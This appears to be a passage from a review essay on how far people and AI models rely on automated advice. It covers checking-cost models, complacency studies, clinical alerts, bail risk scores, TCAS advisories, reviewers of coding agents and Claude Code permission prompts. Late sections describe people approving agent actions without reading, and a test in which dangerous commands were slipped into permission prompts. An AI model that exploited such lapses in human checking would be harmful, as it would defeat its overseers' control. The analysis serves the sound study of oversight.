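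When an experiment does supply the information, Hullman and colleagues distinguish errors in starting beliefs, in updating those beliefs, in choosing, and in reading the display. Studies of learning try to separate the first three. A participant may also misunderstand the task, which can look like any of the four. To separate these problems, Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants the base rates and payoffs, rewarding them by the same rule that researchers use to score them, and asking for their beliefs as well as their choices.

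A related problem arises when researchers tell participants one thing and score them by another. It occurs in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), a study of *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The 46 participants used two AIs in turn to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue from ten symptoms that did not clearly point to any one disease. One AI had learned from balanced data, and the other from data in which 90% of patients had dengue. Participants did not know about this imbalance, but they had read that colds are extremely common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. The researchers selected cases so that each AI was right half of the time.

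When participants' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they took the advice 55% of the time with the balanced AI but only 12% with the unbalanced one. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced AI and 75% with the unbalanced one. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the unbalanced data disrupted people's ability to rely on the AI appropriately, perhaps because they noticed the AI's bias and stopped relying on it.

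But the researchers drew their cases from a pool in which the three diseases were about equally common. A participant who believed what she had read would reject nearly every diagnosis of dengue, and the score would count her as under-relying each time the diagnosis was correct. Participants also neglected base rates by more than the small amount that von Felten and colleagues suggest. Before seeing advice, they chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold, whereas a rational agent given the same symptoms and descriptions would almost never have chosen dengue.

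With the unbalanced AI, participants chose dengue more often as the session went on, even before seeing the advice on a case. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the AI's bias compounding the participants' own. Alternatively, participants may have reasonably inferred that dengue was common among these patients, since the AI kept diagnosing it.

The radiologists had better information. Before starting, they read about CheXpert's performance, learned that it used only the X-ray, saw its output for 50 example patients and answered comprehension questions. Such examples can show a radiologist how often the AI agrees with her, but not which of them is right when they disagree. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or correctly from mistaken beliefs about the AI.

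However, missing information cannot explain every shortfall. Participants in the dot task knew their aid's accuracy and still overruled it too readily. About half of Tatasciore and colleagues' students also saw, on every mission, whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these words meant 90% and 60%, and both figures were accurate. These students relied more on the highly confident advice, but seeing the confidence levels did not improve their overall performance.

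The contingent criterion model suggests why. The students' average criterion was close to the best one for advice with 60% confidence (−0.23, against about −0.22) but far from it for advice with 90% confidence (−0.53, against about −1.2). With the simpler display, they chose the right vehicle on about 86% of the high-confidence missions. They would have chosen correctly on 90% if they had always followed the advice.

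## How often a rational user would check, and how often people do

In most of the experiments so far, people had to accept or reject an aid's advice using only the evidence they were given. At work they can often look for more evidence. For example, a nurse can open the waveform, and an analyst can compare an AI's figures with their source. Checking takes time, so a rational user checks only when she expects the benefit to justify the time.

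### When a check is worth its cost

A check helps only if the aid has made an error, the check reveals it and the user can then do something better. Its expected benefit, or *value of information*, is therefore a product:

value of a check = chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided by catching it.

A rational user checks a report whenever the expected loss a check avoids exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose an AI assistant makes an error in 5% of its reports, a check catches 80% of errors, and catching one avoids a loss of $100. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4. If a newer version makes errors in only 2% of reports, a check is worth $1.60. If a check costs $3, the user should check every report from the old version and none from the new one.

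Errors will then get through in 2% of reports instead of 1%, but the user is better off. Her loss per report falls from 4 with the old version, counting both checks and missed errors, to 2 with the new one, all from missed errors. An observer who saw only that she had stopped checking and that twice as many errors got through might well call her complacent.

Some checks are worth less than the formula implies because they raise false doubts. If a check also wrongly flags 5% of sound reports, and redoing a sound report costs 20, the check's value for the old version drops from 4 to about 3.05, barely more than the check costs. A check is worth nothing if no result would change what the user does.

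*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also models the option of doing the work without the AI. In its model, a user who finds an error redoes the whole task. Suppose the task takes 20 minutes by hand, prompting the AI takes one minute, and a check that catches every error takes eight. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, using it and checking takes 15 minutes on average. If it is wrong 60% of the time, the average rises to 21 minutes, and the user should do the task by hand. A small change in accuracy near the break-even point can therefore reverse the best policy.

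### How long to keep checking

People can also choose how thoroughly to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each further minute is less useful than the one before, and the user should stop when another minute would save less than a minute of later trouble. If an error that gets through costs c minutes and one she catches takes R minutes to repair, the best checking time is

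V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R).

Here q is the AI's error rate, and q† is the rate below which the user should not check at all. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to four error rates.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of drafts in which an error gets through |
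|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Until the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, a better AI saves this user time but does not make her finished work more accurate. That exact pattern depends on the assumed search curve. Lijo found that with other curves, the share of errors that get through changes gradually as the AI improves.

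A user loses more time by overestimating an AI's reliability than by underestimating it. If the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts and she thinks the rate is 1%, she checks for less than a minute and appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A user who thinks an AI is ten times as error-prone as it is loses about seven minutes per draft.

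However, users seldom know the error rate. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.85%. A user who maximises expected payoff doesn't need that much confidence. Under the beta-binomial rule, if her starting belief is equivalent to having seen 19 successes and one failure, her estimate drops below 0.85% after 99 drafts without an error. Early checks are also worth more than the simple formula implies, because she learns from them how much to check later.

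### Complacency and the best rate of monitoring

Human-factors researchers call monitoring automation too little *complacency*, and they have often inferred it from failures that people missed. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that this inference is unsound. A person watching several displays cannot look at them all at once, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To show that she is complacent, a researcher must work out how often she should look and then find that she looks less often. Moray and Inagaki called monitoring at the optimal rate *eutactic*.

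Their argument grew out of work by the psychologist John Senders, who in the 1950s and 1960s studied how often people should look at each dial on a panel. He borrowed a theorem from communications engineering that reconstructing a signal with no frequency above W cycles per second requires about 2W samples a second. A needle that takes at least ten seconds to swing up and back therefore needs a look every five seconds. People in Senders's experiments looked at fast dials more often than slow ones but, like people with sluggish criteria, did not adjust far enough. They tended to look too often at the slowest dials and too seldom at the fastest.

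Senders's basic rule leaves out how serious a missed reading is and how much effort a look takes. Later models of monitoring include both. Gegoff and colleagues note that some theorists consider it adaptive to verify an aid less when it has been reliable in the past.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Under the rule for checking, that would happen if looking were worthwhile at every level of reliability tested. By the model's standard, people in earlier data who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which counts against the explanation that they had grown complacent.

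Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that it affects both experts and novices. A rational operator would also check less when she had other work waiting, because each check would take time from that work, so the pattern alone cannot show whether operators check too little.

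### Checking a diagnosis click by click

Bahner, Hueper and Manzey (2008) set an explicit standard for checking. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. For each fault, the researchers determined which readings a person would need to confirm the diagnosis, then measured complacency by how many of them a participant didn't open. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, about one in five participants followed it, and those who did had generally checked less. Participants who had experienced occasional failures of the aid during training checked more thoroughly than those who had not.

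Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the same method with 56 engineering students, 42 of whom had an aid. Each reading appeared only after a mouse click, so the computer recorded every check. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Before that error, students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which saved effort without making their checks incomplete.

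They also checked less when checking was harder, just as a rational user would drop the hardest checks first. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch the result.

When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, but only one of 14 students working without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Yet 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to check it. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, while students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid.

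In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the aid. Six of these had left out part of the check, four had opened everything but could not correctly recall the contradictory evidence, and one knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, all but four recalled every necessary reading. A count of clicks can therefore overstate how much checking people do. If an inattentive check catches few errors, it is worth much less than the formula gives for a careful one, though it may take almost as long.

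These experiments use a complete check of every diagnosis as the standard, which is optimal only if such a check is always worth the effort. Suppose a wrong repair wastes about a minute and the aid is wrong once in 19 faults, as it was in the first experiment. A perfect check would then save an average of about three seconds per fault. The students needed at least two readings for a check and spent several seconds on each, so if time were all that mattered, they checked too much. But on a real spacecraft a wrong repair could do much more harm, and the students had been told to check every diagnosis. The experiments show how far they departed from those instructions, but the researchers did not specify how bad a wrong repair was relative to the time spent checking, so an optimal rate cannot be calculated.

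Half of the students in the second experiment saw the aid fail once at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen no early failure. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure continued to open 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others, even as their trust ratings slowly recovered. A Bayesian user who had seen the early failure would also stay warier than one who had not. If a user's starting belief were equivalent to having seen 19 successes and one failure, then after 20 correct diagnoses she would expect an error 2.5% of the time if she had seen no early failure, and 4.9% if she had seen one. A check would be worth nearly twice as much to her after the early failure.

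The type of failure also affects what people check. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants to faults for which the aid raised no alarm. These participants then monitored more carefully for missed alarms but checked the aid's diagnoses no more than before. This is high functional specificity in Lee and See's sense, and it is reasonable if how well an aid detects faults is a poor guide to how well it diagnoses them.

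### Paying people to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied the effort of checking and the reward for it. Across five studies, 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The researchers counted as over-reliance every case in which a person accepted a wrong suggestion, whether or not checking would have been worthwhile.

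People who saw no explanation accepted more wrong suggestions in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10, where they could easily find the exit themselves. Drawing the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference at these two sizes, but in 50 by 50 mazes it reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted. A wrong route always passed through a wall, so people could look for the crossing instead of solving the maze. Listing the same route in words ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because the list was laborious to follow. Among 15 people for whom the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion.

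In the fourth study, 114 people earned one cent per correct answer in half of the mazes and 50 cents in the other half. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. Participants in the other studies normally earned a flat $4 for 20 minutes, which values their time at roughly 20 cents a minute. If a participant expects one suggestion in five to be wrong, a perfect check is worth 0.2 cents with the low bonus, which justifies 0.6 seconds of checking at that rate, and 10 cents with the high bonus, which justifies half a minute.

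Nobody can check a route through 2,500 squares in 0.6 seconds, so with the low bonus, a person who cared only about money and time should have accepted every suggestion. The same is true in the first three studies, which paid no bonus. The measure would give that person an over-reliance score of 100%. People who did check must have had other reasons, such as pride, interest or a wish to do what they had agreed to.

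### Sensible economy or misjudged stakes

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice and that people can avoid it when checking is easy enough or the reward is large enough. Their results are good evidence that people respond to effort and rewards, but a person can respond to both and still check far too little. For example, someone who thinks an error would do a tenth of the harm it really would will also check more as checking becomes easier.

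Effort is a convenient explanation because researchers can rarely observe it. If someone skips a check worth 4, researchers can always say that she valued avoiding the effort at more than 4. To test the claim, they need to measure that value separately and then use it to predict how often people check. The fifth maze study took the first step by measuring how much money people thought an explanation was worth. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

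We can also expect people to misjudge what a check is worth. If an aid makes errors in 2% of cases, someone who never checks has about an even chance of getting through 34 cases without an error, so she may conclude that checking is a waste of time. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which people who save effort without bad consequences are encouraged to save more. The loop was weak in their experiments, where students kept opening nearly all the necessary readings, but the sessions lasted hours rather than the years people spend in a job. The people who overestimated language models' accuracy would also have undervalued a check, even if they knew exactly how much harm an error would do.

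The students who opened every reading without taking it in are hard to describe as economising, since they spent the time and gained little from it. They may have been saving mental effort while still appearing to follow instructions. That could make sense for a student who wants to look diligent, but it doesn't help the spacecraft.

Whether skipping a check is rational also depends on whose losses count. Lijo imagines two analysts who use an AI to draft the same brief, which would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes without checking it. If each wrong figure later wastes more than 14 minutes of a colleague's time, their employer loses more time than the 28 minutes the second analyst saved. Her choice may be rational given her own stakes and still be over-reliance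 from the employer's point of view.

When people work faster with an AI but make more mistakes, it can be unclear whether they trusted it too much. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used a language model for a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished sooner than consultants without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have overestimated the model, or they may have judged it correctly but cared little about making errors in an experiment. Lijo suggests varying the stakes, or telling people the model's error rate on the task, to separate the two explanations.

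### Language models that rely on others

Language models increasingly have to decide how far to rely on other systems and on people. Lijo tested a language model as a reviewer of AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures that it could check against company filings, and stated the costs in its instructions. When told the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer switched abruptly from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything as the rate rose past roughly the point where checking became worthwhile. The simple rule produces the same abrupt switch when every check costs the same. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

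In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions in a row. The instructions gave the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best action at every point, taking into account the value of what the model would learn from it.

In one scenario, a model assigns three jobs and can delegate each to a partner or pay for a backup that never fails. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at the type of job that comes first and last. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good rises to 87.5%. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability, which would make it equally likely to be good or bad. This possibility lowers the chance that the partner is good to 72.5%, so it has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at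 the last job. Failure at that job costs 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the backup's 3.5. If the first job fails, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 5.88, and the model should buy the backup.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose optimally in 99.0% of decisions and made all three choices correctly in 314 scenarios. The others chose optimally in 81% to 93% of decisions, averaged over the types of task. Their errors included testing needlessly and failing to test when they should have. In 74 scenarios, models could pay to test one of two partners before work began. The next table combines the results of the other six models and leaves out Sol, which made no errors in these choices.

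| Best first choice | Opportunities for the six models | What they did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 192 | Bought a test 108 times |
| A test | 252 | Skipped testing 21 times |

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free. For example, a test might raise a model's estimate of a partner's reliability from 70% to 85% when the model should rely on the partner at either figure. Others were useful but cost more than they saved. In a scenario about an archive team, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046. All six models bought it, which raised the expected total cost by about 2.5%, from 10.009 to 10.262.

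Models also responded to evidence in the right direction but at the wrong level, as people may do in the maze studies. Chu and Huang gave each model 36 pairs of histories and asked what it would do next. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but both choices were optimal in only 31. In one pair, the best response was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet chose the performance contract after success and an even more protective one after failure.

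Sonnet often passed up chances to learn from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first step was slightly worse in the short term but revealed something useful about a partner, and Sonnet took it only once. In the seven matching scenarios that offered the same kind of information through an explicit audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time. Its willingness to pay for tests was therefore a poor guide to how well it gathered information.

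Because their instructions were complete, Chu and Huang could tell a useful test from a needless one and measure the loss from each mistake, which was not possible in the maze studies or the life-support experiments. The instructions also meet Hullman and colleagues' requirement that participants have enough information to identify the best choice. But they make reliance partly an exercise in probability, and a high score does not show that a model could estimate a partner's reliability from messy evidence. Each model went through each scenario only once, so the results do not show how much its choices vary. Chu and Huang also counted unreadable answers as errors, which lowered some scores for reasons unrelated to reliance.

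A test is worthless in these scenarios only because the stated rules are certain to be true. In ordinary work, a partner's stated error rate may be out of date or wrong by a factor of ten, as it was for Lijo's reviewer. A check that seems unnecessary given the stated rate may be the only way to find out that the rate is wrong.

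## Evidence from systems in everyday use

Hospitals, courts and software companies record what people do with an aid's advice, so anyone with access to the logs can count how often people follow it. The logs are much less help in working out how far people should rely on it. A doctor who overrides an allergy alert may know that the patient took the same drug safely last month, even if the record doesn't mention it. The log shows what happened after she prescribed the drug, but not what would have happened if she had chosen another. It also doesn't show how bad an allergic reaction would be compared with a slower recovery on a second-choice drug.

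### Medication alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly, but doctors can usually override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates of 46.2% to 96.2%. In the data behind *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023.

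In many of the 23 studies, pharmacists or doctors also reviewed patients' charts against a list of criteria, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The table gives Poly and colleagues' figures for one set of intensive care units and one group of outpatients. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate, which assumes the reviewed overrides were typical.

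| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12% |
| Intensive care, drug interactions | 91.9% | 82.0% | 17% |
| Intensive care, dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 54% |
| Intensive care, older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 2% |
| Outpatients, kidney function | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55% |

The override rate alone is a poor guide to how well doctors use alerts. Intensive care doctors overrode nearly all kidney alerts, but reviewers disagreed with them about only 12%. The outpatient doctors overrode fewer but, by their reviewers' standard, wrongly dismissed more than half. According to *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the 40 prescribers who saw the most kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest averaged 70%. Those who overrode most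 often were slightly less likely to be right.

Some of the difference between studies may come from the reviewers. For drug-interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0% in one study to over 80% in others. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* relies less on opinion, because it checks whether the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert.

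Reviewers judge whether an override was acceptable, whereas a rational agent compares the expected harm of following an alert with that of ignoring it. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, EHRIntelligence reports, doctors overrode all 37,100 kidney alerts that recommended changing a dose. Reviewers called 12.5% of the alerts and 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. A doctor who knew only that 12.5% of the alerts were appropriate should follow all of them if ignoring an appropriate alert is more than seven times as bad as following an inappropriate one, and otherwise none. Doctors know more than that, so they should have been able to pick out some of the appropriate alerts. That they followed none suggests that they had stopped treating the alerts as evidence, unless they adjusted the doses later.

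Most of these reviews examine only overrides, so they can detect under-reliance but not over-reliance. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* covers 200 alerts that doctors overrode and 182 that they accepted, for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often override. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant. Doctors therefore accepted at least 154 irrelevant alerts, and may have changed sound prescriptions because of them, but wrongly overrode at most 28. One kind of error may be much more harmful than the other, however. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

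Compliance also depends on how the software presents an alert. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. The mandatory alerts presumably covered the most dangerous prescriptions, but they were probably the hardest to bypass, so compliance with them is poor evidence of trust.

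### Judges and risk scores

American bail judges often see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Researchers call either outcome misconduct. Nobody can tell from a court file whether a defendant jailed before trial would have committed a crime if released.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 80, of whom 70 are the same people. Nine of those 70 commit misconduct, as do three of the ten whom only the judge released, so her misconduct rate is 12 in 80, or 15%. The algorithm's rate can't be calculated from court records, because the judge detained the other ten people it would have released. It would be 11% if none of those ten would have committed misconduct and 24% if all of them would have.

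*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem with 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Filling in the missing outcomes with the best and worst cases would have shown only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

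They narrowed this range by using the court's shift system, which assigned defendants to strict or lenient judges largely by chance. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants the judge released, then extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate the rate the algorithm would have produced at different levels of leniency.

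Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that judges would not look unskilled just because they preferred to release more people. The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, so the judges had released people slightly riskier than average.

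The comparison with chance is less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be below half. The 90% figure is firmer, because at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient real judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants.

Most of these judges would have done better by adopting the algorithm's ranking, so they fell below the rational baseline. But an estimated 10% outperformed the algorithm, and a ban on overrides would have made those judges' decisions worse. Years of experience did not predict which judges were in this more skilled group, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in it.

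The judges may have had information that the algorithm lacked, but it seems to have misled them more than it helped. In this court, they generally decided before the hearing, using a written report that the researchers could also read. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings such as a threat to a witness. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

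Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks what a researcher must assume to infer that a judge made a mistake when the judge's preferences and information are both unknown. With no assumptions, almost any decision can be rational. A judge who detains low-risk older defendants might know something about them that the researcher doesn't, or might consider their offences more serious. The researcher must assume that some recorded characteristic, such as age, affects the judge's decision only through what it suggests about risk. She also needs limits on how often the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Random assignment of judges can provide these limits.

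Mistakes then show up when a judge's decisions about different groups imply contradictory risk thresholds. A judge with accurate beliefs releases everyone below some level of risk and detains everyone above it, so whatever private information she has, the people she releases must on average be below that level and those she detains above it. Suppose 30% of the younger defendants a judge releases commit misconduct, while at most 20% of the older ones she detains would have. If age matters only as a clue to risk, no threshold fits both figures, so her beliefs must be wrong. By this test, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes. This is lower than Angelova and colleagues' 90% partly because the test counts only judges whose decisions no private information could justify.

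Overrides by parole officers look better, since *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that parolees reoffended less when officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended. But stricter supervision might also have reduced reoffending among parolees whose recommendations the officers didn't override. To show that officers chose the right people, a researcher would need to compare the benefit for those they chose with the benefit for others, and to count the cost of the extra supervision.

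### Instructions that pilots must obey

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which issues instructions called resolution advisories to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes dangerously close. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* calls an immediate and correct response essential. Pilots should follow an advisory even when it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control, so the officially optimal level of reliance is 100%.

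This rule is easy to defend because the threshold for acting is low. If a collision is a million times as bad as a needless change of altitude, a pilot should obey an advisory whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about one in a million. Disobeying can be dangerous even when the pilot can see the other aircraft. When both aircraft receive advisories, the systems coordinate them, so a pilot who descends instead of climbing may fly into the other's path.

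Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined radar data covering nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. They scored 1,176 collision-avoidance advisories that had lasted at least eight seconds. In their article on the study, *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA*, they classify only 38% as followed. According to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of all cases. They did not follow the remaining advisories.

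The 38% depends partly on when the researchers checked the aircraft. The international standard allows a pilot five seconds to react. An aircraft in level flight then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a pilot who met the standard exactly would just fail a test at eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second scoring method that allows for reaction time and acceleration, and they also checked aircraft after 12 and 16 seconds. Compliance improved markedly by 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%.

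The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. A pilot may have misread the display, obeyed a controller, or seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary. Only the last is clearly a judgment about the system. Correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft at their closest point, and incorrect ones reduced it. This supports the rule, but it does not show how many collisions better compliance would prevent.

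### People who supervise coding agents

Software developers have no such rule for how often to accept the work of AI agents, which write code, run commands and submit changes for review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had reviewed agents' submissions to public software projects during 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

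Very different changes could produce this rise in approvals. The table shows hypothetical cases, each with 100 submissions at the start and 100 at the end, in which approvals rise from 28 to 42.

| What happened | Good submissions, start and end | Reviewer's errors, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| The agents improved and she kept pace | 28, then 42 | None, then none |
| She stopped looking carefully | 28, then 28 | None, then 14 bad ones approved |
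| She learned to recognise good work | 42, then 42 | 14 good ones held back, then none |
| The agents improved faster than her opinion of them | 42, then 70 | 14 good ones held back, then 28 |

A log of approvals is the same in all four rows. In the last row, the reviewer approves more over time but under-relies by more than she did at the start.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because comments became rarer as approvals rose. They argue that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust the agents would still inspect their code just as closely as before. But by the rule for checking, a rational reviewer inspects less as errors become rarer. Even a careful reviewer also finds less to comment on when the code is good. A follow-up using the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found no significant decline in how specific or constructive the comments were.

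Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Approvals of agent-written code also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which suggests that better agents are not the whole explanation. This evidence is weak, though, because each reviewer's experience increases over time, and reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. A second, independent review of a random sample of both approved and unapproved submissions would provide one.

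People who work with an agent directly can also supervise it while it runs. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

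Experienced users may interrupt more often because they watch more closely, or because more of them have turned off the permission prompts and can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Users who approve every step can refuse permission instead. Anthropic notes in its study that some users may have turned the prompts off simply because they never liked that default. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

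Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be so, but a perfectly careful user would also approve 99% of actions if 99% were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they don't approve everything out of habit. A plan is also more likely than a single action to need changing, so reading it is more worthwhile.

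Reading every prompt can be a poor use of time. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, reading each prompt takes five seconds, and a reader catches 80% of the dangerous ones. Reading is then worthwhile only if a dangerous command would lose the developer more than about 17 hours of work. A developer could reasonably skip reading the prompts when working on a scratch copy, but not when working with access to a company's live database.

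Anthropic also ran a test in which the right answer was known. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt whose text the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is much better evidence of over-reliance than the approval rate, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline within sessions is harder to interpret, because people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often than people who read each one. A Bayesian would also become less cautious after a run of harmless prompts.

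In the same test, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%. A user who lets auto mode approve actions in her place therefore relies more on automation and may be safer as a result.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not asked for. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

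### Whose payoff the standard should use

The person who decides often faces different consequences from the people affected, as with Lijo's analyst, who saved time at her employer's expense. The public may blame a judge for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody will know if she detains someone who would have done no harm.

Suppose that, for the public, a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention. By the threshold rule, a judge acting for the public should detain defendants whose risk is above 20%. If blame makes a wrongful release 19 times as bad for her as a wrongful detention, she will detain everyone above 5%. Detaining defendants between 5% and 20% is then rational for her but too harsh from the public's point of view, even if she understands the risk scores perfectly.

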